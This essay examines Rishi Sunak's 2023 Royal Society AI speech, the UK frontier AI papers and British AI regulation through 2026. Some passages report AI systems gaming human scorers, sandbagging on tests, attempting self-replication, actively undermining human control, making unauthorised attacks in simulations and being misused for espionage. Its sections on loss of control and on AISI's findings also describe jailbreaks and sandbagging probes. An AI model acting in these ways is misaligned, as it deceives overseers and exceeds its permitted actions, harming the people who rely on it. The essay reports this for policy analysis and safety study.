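# Rishi Sunak's Royal Society speech on AI and the UK government's frontier AI papers, October 2023

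## The speech: what Sunak said, announced and declined to do

On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a speech on artificial intelligence in London at the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. A week later he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems.

His government had settled its general approach to AI in a March white paper, which left AI to existing regulators, each in its own field. For example, Ofcom, the communications regulator, would deal with AI-generated content online (Gill and Shepley, 2023, *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*). In May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside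 pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In June, Sunak announced the summit in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). He also said that a new expert taskforce on AI safety had a budget of £100 million and that those three companies had promised early or priority access to their models.

The day before the Royal Society speech, the government published three papers online about "frontier AI". It defined the term, as Computer Weekly reported in *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The main paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* (2023), was a discussion paper for the summit. The other two were a security assessment to 2025, which drew partly on intelligence, and a study of possible futures to 2030 by the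 Government Office for Science, which gives science advice across government. None of the three was government policy, and the discussion paper carries an explicit notice to that effect.

### The argument

Sunak said it would have been easy to give a speech about AI's opportunities. He had come that morning from Moorfields Eye Hospital, where staff were building a model to detect disease from a single picture of the eye. He turned instead to the dangers. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) named chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse, and then, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", the risk that "humanity could lose control of AI completely". After reading out the May statement on extinction, he immediately added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" and that some experts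 thought it would never happen.

The two halves of that passage are more consistent than the headlines suggested. Sunak argued that even if the probability is low and experts dispute it, the harm would be so grave that a government has to prepare. He didn't estimate the probability or explain how people might lose control. Instead, he said that many of the biggest developers had themselves given warning, and that leaders therefore had a duty to take the matter seriously. Such warnings are hard to weigh. The developers know their systems best, and a warning about one's own product is usually more credible than a boast, but describing a product as dangerously powerful can also promote it.

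Sunak then said that only the AI companies were testing their models, and that they did not always understand what those models might become capable of. They were also competing, he said, to build the best models fastest (the discussion paper covers these weak safety incentives at more length). He concluded that the country "should not rely on them marking their own homework". His claim that only the companies were testing was slightly too strong, because OpenAI had let an outside non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, though by invitation. Sunak added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. He did not explain why, but the obvious reason is that governments have information about weapons and adversaries that they will not share with software companies.

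These arguments support having a public examiner, but Sunak did not go on to propose legal powers. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said. He cited a presumption in favour of innovation, which he called a point of principle, and asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He wanted the state to build the capacity to test AI first, so he announced an AI Safety Institute, which would examine new types of AI and publish its work for other countries to use.

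The rest of the speech covered the summit and the economy. Sunak said that at Bletchley he would seek a first international statement on the nature of the risks and propose a global expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. On the economy, he listed almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computing and a further £100 million to speed up the use of AI in treating previously incurable diseases.

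He also defended his decision to invite China, which he knew some people opposed. He said there could be no serious strategy "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". China attended and signed the summit's declaration. The case for the invitation has since grown stronger because a safety agreement without China would leave out software that anyone in Britain can install, a reason Sunak did not give. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observe that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and which are hard to control after release. The AI Security Institute, as Sunak's institute is now named, found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as skilled in cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four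 to seven months earlier.

### Is ignorance a reason to wait?

Journalists pressed Sunak on regulation after the speech. According to City AM, in *Rishi Sunak: UK shouldn't 'rush to regulate' AI despite dossier of dangers*, he replied that even the developers did not fully understand the technology, which made it hard to say how best to regulate it. He said Britain usually got regulation right, with proportionate, principles-based rules. He said the government would "first build the understanding" and move to something more practical later, "when we know exactly what we're dealing with".

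That last condition is hard to meet. Sunak himself described AI as developing at breathtaking speed, with each new wave more advanced than the last. A government may therefore never know exactly what it is dealing with, and if it has to wait until it does, it might never legislate.

Sunak treated uncertainty as a reason to hold back on regulation, which is in tension with the first half of the speech. There he had argued that uncertainty about extinction was no excuse for inaction when the stakes were high enough. Someone who accepts that argument can fairly ask why it does not also support precaution in law, such as a duty on developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

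His point about understanding is a reasonable argument against detailed technical rules, since a statute that fixed a list of dangerous capabilities in 2023 would probably have aged badly. It is a much weaker argument against duties that would improve understanding, such as a duty to give a public body access to a model before release or to report serious incidents. Parliament could have written those without knowing how the models worked inside. Without them, the new institute depended only on the promise of access that three companies had made in June. Sunak presented this access as a national advantage that the companies had granted to Britain alone. But they could withdraw it, and the institute could examine only what they agreed to share, which left it in a weak position.

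The government had a better case than Sunak's rhetorical question suggested, and Gill and Shepley, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, set out much of it. Britain could not halt AI development, and domestic rules stricter than international standards might only push developers abroad or leave them behind their competitors. Delay would help only if a country used the time to build international agreement or prepare its own people. Gill and Shepley wanted firm rules on how people use AI and caution about limits on its development, though they accepted that much more burdensome precautions might be necessary if existential threats from artificial general intelligence came closer. They also saw a risk in light regulation, since Britain could lose influence over global rules if the United States and the European Union wrote strict ones together.

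This argument supports only a refusal to restrict development. It gives little reason to reject a legal right to inspect, which would have burdened developers far less than a licensing scheme and served the institute's purpose.

### Reception

The best-known complaint about the speech was that Sunak favoured speculative dangers over present harms. Most of the critics Computer Weekly quoted making this complaint had spoken the day before, on a panel at the Royal Society, so they were criticising the government's emphasis over the preceding months. Ben Brooks, head of policy at the AI company Stability AI, said that talk of the frontier narrowed attention to "a small basket of speculative risks" and neglected everyday ones. He also thought the possible collapse of competition received too little attention. Brooks's company was competing with the largest developers, but Gina Neff, who ran a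 centre on technology and democracy at the University of Cambridge, raised a similar worry from outside the industry. She asked who would profit if a few firms came to own the infrastructure of the economy, and said this question was not up for discussion at Bletchley. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch and Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute drew attention to the labour behind the models, including the work of labelling training data.

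Two replies addressed the speech itself. Andrew Pakes, deputy general secretary of the trade union Prospect, objected that the summit had no place for workers or unions although employers were already using AI in recruitment and discipline. Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow technology secretary, wanted Sunak to back his words with action and complained in City AM that the country had yet to see concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models.

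Sunak also won approval, some of it qualified. Gill and Shepley thought he was right to seek the benefits of AI and understood how hard it is to regulate, but they asked for far more attention to jobs, misinformation and infrastructure at home. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) were warmer in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, calling the creation of the institute an increasingly shrewd bet.

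Sunak had an answer for critics who said he was ignoring present harms. He said the institute's remit ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme risks. The summit programme was also wider than the critics implied. The UK government promised sessions on election disruption, bias, crime and online safety in its press release for the papers, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, although the main focus was misuse and loss of control. Sunak's reply was fair in October 2023, but it no longer held once the institute changed its name.

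### The institute since 2023

The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 Kyle, by then technology secretary in a Labour government, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and his department announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers had now made it official policy for the state's main testing body to concentrate on severe risks, as critics had feared in 2023.

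The institute has done well as a technical organisation. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it has over a hundred technical experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. But it is still, as at the start, a directorate inside a government department, with no legal power to compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe its access as under threat. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November 2026 report adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

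### The expert panel

Sunak's panel took a looser form than his comparison with the climate panel suggested. At Bletchley, the governments backed a report on the state of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. As with the climate panel, experts from many countries summarise existing research without recommending policies. But the climate panel is a permanent body of 195 member governments, whose delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line. Some thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers to Bengio's report, and the British institute supplies the secretariat, but Bengio and his writers decide what goes into it. This makes the report quicker to produce, which matters because a seven-year cycle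 would be useless in this field, but it also means that no government has endorsed the findings.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a body closer to a standing institution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and report every year. The panel has the global membership that Sunak asked for, and it now operates alongside Bengio's report.

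### The law that has not come

Labour went into the July 2024 election promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It won, and Kyle took over the department he had criticised for its silence. More than two years later, under a second Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, no such law exists. General statutes on data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety still regulate AI, much as planned in the white paper of March 2023. Ministers have acted on particular abuses, such as using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. In September 2026 a government spokesperson conceded, in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), that nobody should assume the existing framework will always be enough.

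Ministers' statements that autumn were inconsistent. At the Labour conference, Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, cites John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought the minister was overstating English law. Developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners, but that falls well short of a ban. On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, he also told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He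 could only appeal to them, because the government had no power to halt a release, which is one of ten gaps that MPs on the business committee listed five weeks later.

The nearest thing to a frontier AI law is the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the government tabled on 19 October 2026. Its stated aim, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the detail left to secondary legislation. Smith (2026), however, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company or a data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever in the world it was. Ministers could then inspect the developer, order tests and impose sanctions, she says. She also objects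 that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause. Her reading may prove right once the secondary legislation exists, but the committee, reporting a month after the amendment, still found no legislative framework for frontier AI and no statutory power of access to models.

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that international agreement on common principles should come before a British AI bill. He hopes to secure this through a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, covering human oversight, transparency and incident reporting, independent evaluation, and steering AI towards beneficial uses. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he admitted the cyber bill does not fully address the wider problem. It also notes that there is no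 timetable for a dedicated law.

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a frontier AI law outright. He said testing before release should not become a legal duty because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models and no single country could pass such a law alone. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, adds that officials fear a new regulator could threaten the institute's early access to American systems. The reason for waiting has changed since 2023, when Sunak said the state did not understand the models well enough to regulate them. The institute, which the state has built since then, understands them well enough to report that two OpenAI systems broke its hardest hacking test in five hours. Ministers now hold back partly to protect the access that companies give it voluntarily.

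Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, answers that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. How many model releases such terms would delay or prevent is uncertain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a binding AI law and Britain does not, so the gap between them gives a rough idea of the effect of such a law, though data protection and other rules also hold releases back. A difference of four percentage points is significant, but well short of the loss of access that Reynolds described.

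## The discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI

*Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (UK government, 2023), the main paper, reviews existing research on AI risk and argues for more. Its PDF edition is subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". The paper contains no new experiments and recommends no law. It covers only general-purpose models, mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and leaves out powerful systems with one narrow skill, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

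Eight outside experts commented on the paper. Yoshua Bengio, who later led the international report on AI safety, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had both warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was known for exposing exaggerated claims about the technology. Sara Hooker of the company Cohere had tested popular methods for explaining a model's decisions and found many unreliable. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, studied how developers release their systems and how this affects society. William Isaac worked on ethics at Google DeepMind, Alexander Babuta on security at the Alan Turing Institute, and John McDermid on safety engineering at the University of York. The UK government states that the paper does not represent the experts' views, so readers cannot tell whose view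 prevailed where they disagreed. The mix of experts may explain why a qualification follows almost every alarming sentence.

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2023), in *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks*, noted that the government had included a wide range of risks, from deepfakes to threats to human existence. The discussion paper's introduction calls a loss of trust in AI the overarching risk, because it would deny people the technology's benefits. That is an odd choice for a paper that goes on to discuss catastrophes, since distrust is a sensible response to AI systems if they are unsafe.

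### Why models kept improving

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word in millions or billions of documents and learns from its mistakes. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller, selected datasets so that it behaves as they want. The great majority of the computing power, or compute, goes into pre-training.

The UK government attributed progress to compute, data and algorithms. The compute developers used for training had grown 55 million-fold over a decade, mostly because they spent more on it. Each year, better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given result. Training datasets had grown by more than 50% a year, which compounds to almost sixtyfold over ten years.

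The gains from compute and algorithms multiply. For example, if better algorithms halve the compute needed every year, each unit of compute achieves 1,024 times as much after ten years. Combined with a 55 million-fold increase in compute, that is equivalent to about 56 billion times the original compute. The result depends heavily on the halving time. If it were sixteen months instead of twelve, the product would be about 10 billion. The 55 million figure is also uncertain. A footnote in the paper says that spending grows by about 200% a year and the price of compute falls by about 30% a year, which together give only about 2 million-fold growth over ten years. These rates therefore probably describe a different period or set of models.

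Developers can also improve a model after training by wording requests better, connecting the model to tools such as a web browser, or writing a "scaffold", a program that has the model plan a task and carry it out step by step. The paper warns that many people could do this because it needs little compute, so a model may turn out to be more capable than it appeared in tests. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing more than 30 systems, later confirmed how much scaffolds matter. It is dated 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). With a better scaffold, one model reached the same score on a set of security tasks while processing about 13% as much text.

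Researchers can predict quite well how accurately a model will guess the next word, given its compute and data. That accuracy is averaged over all kinds of text and correlates with average performance across many tests. Any single skill contributes little to the average, so the average can rise smoothly while the skill is still missing. Wei and colleagues, whom the paper cites, documented abilities that showed no improvement up to a certain scale and then appeared suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many such jumps come from the scoring, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. On ten-step problems that earn credit only if every step is right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves about one in a thousand, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time solves about a third. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, developers cannot predict which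 dangerous tasks a larger model will be able to do.

The paper predicted rapid progress for several more years. It estimated that keeping up the pace beyond 2030 would require new sources of data and hundreds of billions of pounds for a single training run. (A footnote gives a figure of $150 billion, based on tripling a $50 million cost every year for seven years, but that calculation comes to about $109 billion.) The paper also said AI might speed up AI research, leaving less time to prepare.

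### Six conditions that make harm more likely

Before discussing particular harms, the UK government sets out six conditions that could make many of them worse. One is that people use frontier models for open-ended tasks, such as conversation and programming, so developers cannot foresee every situation. Developers also cannot write a complex goal directly in code, so they teach it indirectly, often from human judgements, and the model may learn something else. In one experiment the paper cites, an AI meant to grasp a ball learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people scoring it.

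Weak evaluation makes such failures hard to catch. Developers design the learning process, but the resulting model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that they cannot interpret. Tests reveal only the problems they happen to trigger, and in 2023 there were no agreed standards for testing.

The use of open-weight models is also hard to track, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its safety features and run it in private. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor users and withdraw access, although others may still copy some of the model's abilities by training on its answers. The paper accepts that open release is essential for innovation and safety research. But the risk has grown as open models have caught up. In AISI's cyber tests, they were six to ten months behind through most of 2025, and later four to seven months behind.

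A fourth condition was the lack of safety standards for AI. Standards bodies were still drafting them, and governments had little capacity to check models themselves, whereas industries such as aviation and nuclear power had long-established safety practices.

The paper's argument about incentives is the most important of the six for policy. The paper compares AI to carbon emissions because a company that causes harm bears only part of the harm, and so spends too little on preventing it. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer £10 million and prevents £50 million of expected harm, of which £5 million would fall on the developer. Society would gain £40 million, but the developer would lose £5 million. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that delays a release to make it safer may lose customers to one that does not. Even a cautious company may therefore be unwilling to commit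 to such delays alone. Countries face a similar problem, since each bears the burden of its own restraint while others share the benefit.

This standard economic argument shows that developers will probably invest too little in safety, but not how large the shortfall will be. Developers bear some of the cost themselves through lawsuits and damaged reputations. Later evidence supports the view that investment matters. AISI found that general capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and that protection depended mostly on the effort a company put in. Its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but this took ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The usual remedies for this kind of market failure are taxes, liability or regulation. The paper recommends none of them, and the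 next day Sunak said he would not rush to regulate.

The last condition is market concentration. Training costs keep small companies out, and a leading developer can use its customers' data and its own AI to extend its lead. The paper warns that consumers could have less choice and less say over their personal data. This worry partly conflicts with the previous one, because fewer developers might race less and be easier to supervise.

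### Societal harms and misuse

The section on societal harms covers misinformation, disruption to jobs, and bias. It cites an Ofcom study in which 30% of UK adults who go online were unsure whether information was true or did not consider the question. The study shows how vulnerable people are to false information, but not whether AI makes the problem worse. AISI has since tested this by comparing people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. AISI cautions that other studies have found otherwise.

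Under misuse, the paper covers disinformation, cyber-attacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Its most concrete finding on disinformation comes from the developers of GPT-3, who asked people to tell its news articles from those written by humans. People were right about 52% of the time for the largest models, hardly better than guessing. The paper is more tentative about weapons. Experts disagreed about the danger, and researchers had not yet checked whether AI helped more than an ordinary web search. AISI later made that comparison for one task, writing experimental protocols for viral recovery. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. That is substantial help with planning, but a protocol is only one step towards a successful experiment.

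### How people might lose control

The UK government describes two ways people could lose control of AI. In the gradual version, organisations hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, and competition pushes others to follow. People also trust it too much. In a Deloitte survey, 43% of users of generative AI wrongly believed it always gave factually correct answers. As the economy comes to depend on these systems, taking back control becomes costly and risky. If the systems' goals differ from people's, society may move in a direction that nobody chose, and people may struggle to stop this even if they see it happening.

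This version does not require AI to want power, which makes it harder to dismiss. But the paper supports it only weakly, with examples of medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients and recommendation systems that increased the consumption of extremist content. The owners of those faulty systems could have switched them off, and the argument needs evidence that AI systems are becoming harder to switch off. There is now some evidence of the first step, the handover. AISI examined more than 1,000 interfaces that connect AI agents to financial tools and found that new ones increasingly allowed agents to carry out transactions instead of only reading data.

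In the other version, AI systems actively reduce human control. A system would need both the disposition to do this and the capability to succeed against people who try to stop it. The disposition could come from a person, such as a terrorist, who gives the system a harmful goal. It could also arise by accident, because developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend. Researchers have seen many unintended goals in the laboratory. Many possible goals are easier to achieve with less human interference, so a system that consistently pursues one of them might resist control without anyone telling it to.

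The paper considers an AI system's ability to manipulate people, hack, and copy itself and adapt. To cause a catastrophe, the system would also have to gain or be given control over important systems, such as military or financial ones. A sceptic can dispute the risk of catastrophe by rejecting any one of these conditions.

The paper cited several pieces of evidence on manipulation. In an online study by Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media was good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. People who had used the assistant agreed with its side considerably more often in a survey afterwards. So a model can change people's opinions while appearing only to help them write. But the researchers chose the slant, and the study did not test whether a model would try to influence people for its own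 ends. The paper also cited a simple deception game in which larger models lied more persuasively. AISI has since found in large experiments that persuasiveness increases with model size, and increases more with training aimed at persuasion.

The paper briefly reports several objections from sceptics. Some thought that such capabilities would never develop, or that nobody could judge how plausible such hypothetical scenarios were. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that talk of extinction distracted from harms that AI was already causing. Their objection is about priorities and could be right even if the risk is real.

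Bender returned to the subject with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in *「超知能」近づく？* (2026). They argue that recent hacking incidents were really security failures, and that calling a model "runaway" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They are right that the company remains responsible. But a company can be to blame for poor security while its model also behaves in ways nobody asked for, so their argument does not settle whether the model is dangerous.

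### How the claims of 2023 have aged

The paper said that AI agents in 2023 struggled with most tasks, often got stuck in loops and could not correct themselves. It cited a test by ARC Evals (now METR) in which agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could not consistently list the top ten BBC news articles. This assessment is now badly out of date. AISI found that in late 2023 the best models completed under 5% of software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, and that by mid-2025 they completed over 40%.

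METR introduced a more general measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the model's chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which its chance of success is one half. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it works.

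METR added GPT-5 to its results in August 2025, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks that November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models were also getting harder to measure. On METR's original chart the horizon doubled about every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), and the update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The trend is more certain than the exact hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while systematic errors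 could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that equal multiples do not mean equal progress, because going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

These tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually score them, while real work is messier, so a long horizon on them does not mean that AI can do a day of any office job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data on research work inside AI companies. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Judgement is another weak point. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Even so, the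 agents of 2026 are far more capable than those the paper described.

The statement that no AI system could replicate autonomously has held up better, though models have come closer to doing so. In AISI's 11 simplified tests of the skills involved, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and compute than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement may not hold for the systems of late 2026.

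Evidence on disposition is mixed. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly to hide its abilities. It found no model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, though a few detected they were being tested and behaved differently. But in September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

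In 2023, researchers studying how models work internally could explain only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy models. They have since moved on to commercial models, and in 2025 Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to produce its answers. But researchers are still far from being able to certify that a model is safe. AISI trained probes to detect sandbagging from a model's internal activity, and the probes worked well on small models but less well on a larger one doing a more complex task.

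The paper's forecast for human-level AI was cautious. In some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 above 10%. At most a fifth of those invited replied. The paper added that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect such systems within twenty years. This is compatible with the survey results, because someone can give an event a more than 10% chance and still think it unlikely.

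Some forecasters now expect much shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They are a small group with a particular interest in rapid progress, and their milestone is narrower than human-level AI. But they shortened their forecast partly because METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. If that estimate is right, the acceleration that the discussion paper described as possible has already begun.

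## The security assessment of generative AI to 2025

Most of the threats that Sunak listed in his speech also appear in the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. It is six pages long and deals only with generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images, audio or video. Officials drew on research, expert opinion, public sources and intelligence assessments. They left out military uses. Because the technology was changing quickly and nobody agreed on how to measure it, they looked only about 18 months ahead. (For the years to 2030, the Government Office for Science wrote scenarios instead.)

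Governments usually keep intelligence assessments for ministers and officials, so it was unusual to publish a paper that drew on them. In May 2025 the minister Pat McFadden still presented such a release as noteworthy. He told a security conference "today we are declassifying an intelligence assessment" when he launched a later report on AI and cyber-attacks, according to Tech Monitor.

The 2023 paper gives no references for its judgements and does not mark which of them rest on intelligence. Readers cannot tell, for example, whether its forecasts about terrorists come from knowledge of real plots or from general expert opinion.

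### The probability yardstick

Officials used terms from the probability yardstick, a scale shared by British intelligence analysts, in many of their forecasts. Each term stands for a range of percentages.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
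| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Analysts need a scale because people understand words for probability very differently. In the 1950s Sherman Kent of the CIA asked colleagues what odds they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had all approved, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who puts a chance at 22% has to choose between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely".

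The terms can still mislead readers who skip the yardstick, which comes at the end of the web version. Officials thought it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, which meant a chance of about three in ten, higher than the word may suggest. Many other sentences use words such as "could" and "potential", which are not on the yardstick and don't indicate a specific probability.

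### More of the same risks

The central judgement was that up to 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. A fraudster who already sent fake messages, for instance, could send more of them in better English. Officials thought it almost certain that less skilled people would become able to carry out attacks previously beyond them. The central judgement is sensible but hard to refute, because almost any harm, including hacking by an AI system, counts as an existing risk if described broadly enough.

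Officials ranked digital risks, such as cybercrime and fraud, as the most likely and most harmful in the period to 2025. They expected risks to politics and society to become as significant as digital ones, and physical risks to rise as companies built AI into infrastructure. They did not explain how they had compared harms as different as a ransomware attack and a loss of trust in elections.

*Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* lists six types of risk. Cyber-attacks could become faster, larger and more effective. Building AI into critical services would increase digital vulnerabilities by giving attackers new targets. Realistic fakes could erode trust in information and undermine criminal trials. Political and societal influence could grow as disinformation became more persuasive and easier to aim at particular people. Organisations might use AI insecurely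 or inappropriately, and so leak data, discriminate against people or come to rely on a few fragile suppliers. AI could also help violent groups assemble knowledge about weapons, including chemical and biological ones, a risk also covered in the discussion paper's chapter on misuse.

Loss of control is not on the list, although Sunak and the discussion paper gave it much attention. Officials treated AI mostly as a tool that people might misuse or use carelessly. They allowed for other dangers only by saying that unanticipated risks were almost certain to emerge.

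Two of the assessment's judgements support a stronger policy than the one Sunak announced. The first was that regulation around the world was highly likely to be failing to anticipate future developments, and the second was that governments were highly likely to lack full insight into private companies' progress. The next day Sunak announced an institute to improve that insight, but he did not announce a law to guarantee it.

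### The forecasts and their outcomes

| Forecast of October 2023 | Probability of the event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of development is "unlikely" to slow | 25–35% | It did not slow |
| Open models are "highly unlikely" to be more capable than leading commercial ones by 2025 | 10–20% | They stayed some months behind |
| Generative AI is "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" | 25–35% | It did not by the end of 2025; in 2026 models broke into simulated networks unaided |
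| Criminals will "highly likely" use AI to make fraud, abuse images and other crimes more frequent and sophisticated | 80–90% | True of abuse videos in 2025; harder to establish for fraud |
| Criminals are "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware | None given | Depends on the meaning of "novel" |
| Physical supply chains will "almost certainly" still impede sophisticated physical attacks | 95–100% | No public evidence against it by the end of 2025 |
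| Synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026 | None given | Plausible for new web articles, but impossible to score |

AISI applied METR's time-horizon measure to cyber tasks and found that the horizon grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months or faster. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any of the tasks that normally require ten years of experience.

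Open models improved just as quickly but did not take the lead. At the end of 2025, AISI cited outside data that put them four to eight months behind. They came closest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3. The forecast was right, but a lead of a few months gives little protection because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model once it catches up.

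### Hacking up to the end of 2025

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that defends British networks, has since published assessments using the same yardstick. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, covered the next two years and assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI. It predicted that AI would help unskilled criminals most with deceiving their victims, while more advanced uses would remain limited to well-resourced states. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, again predicted better versions of existing techniques, and judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely in the period to 2027.

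The most serious test of that view came six months later. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how spies had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. The tool did 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), and the spies targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic was highly confident that a group backed by the Chinese state was responsible.

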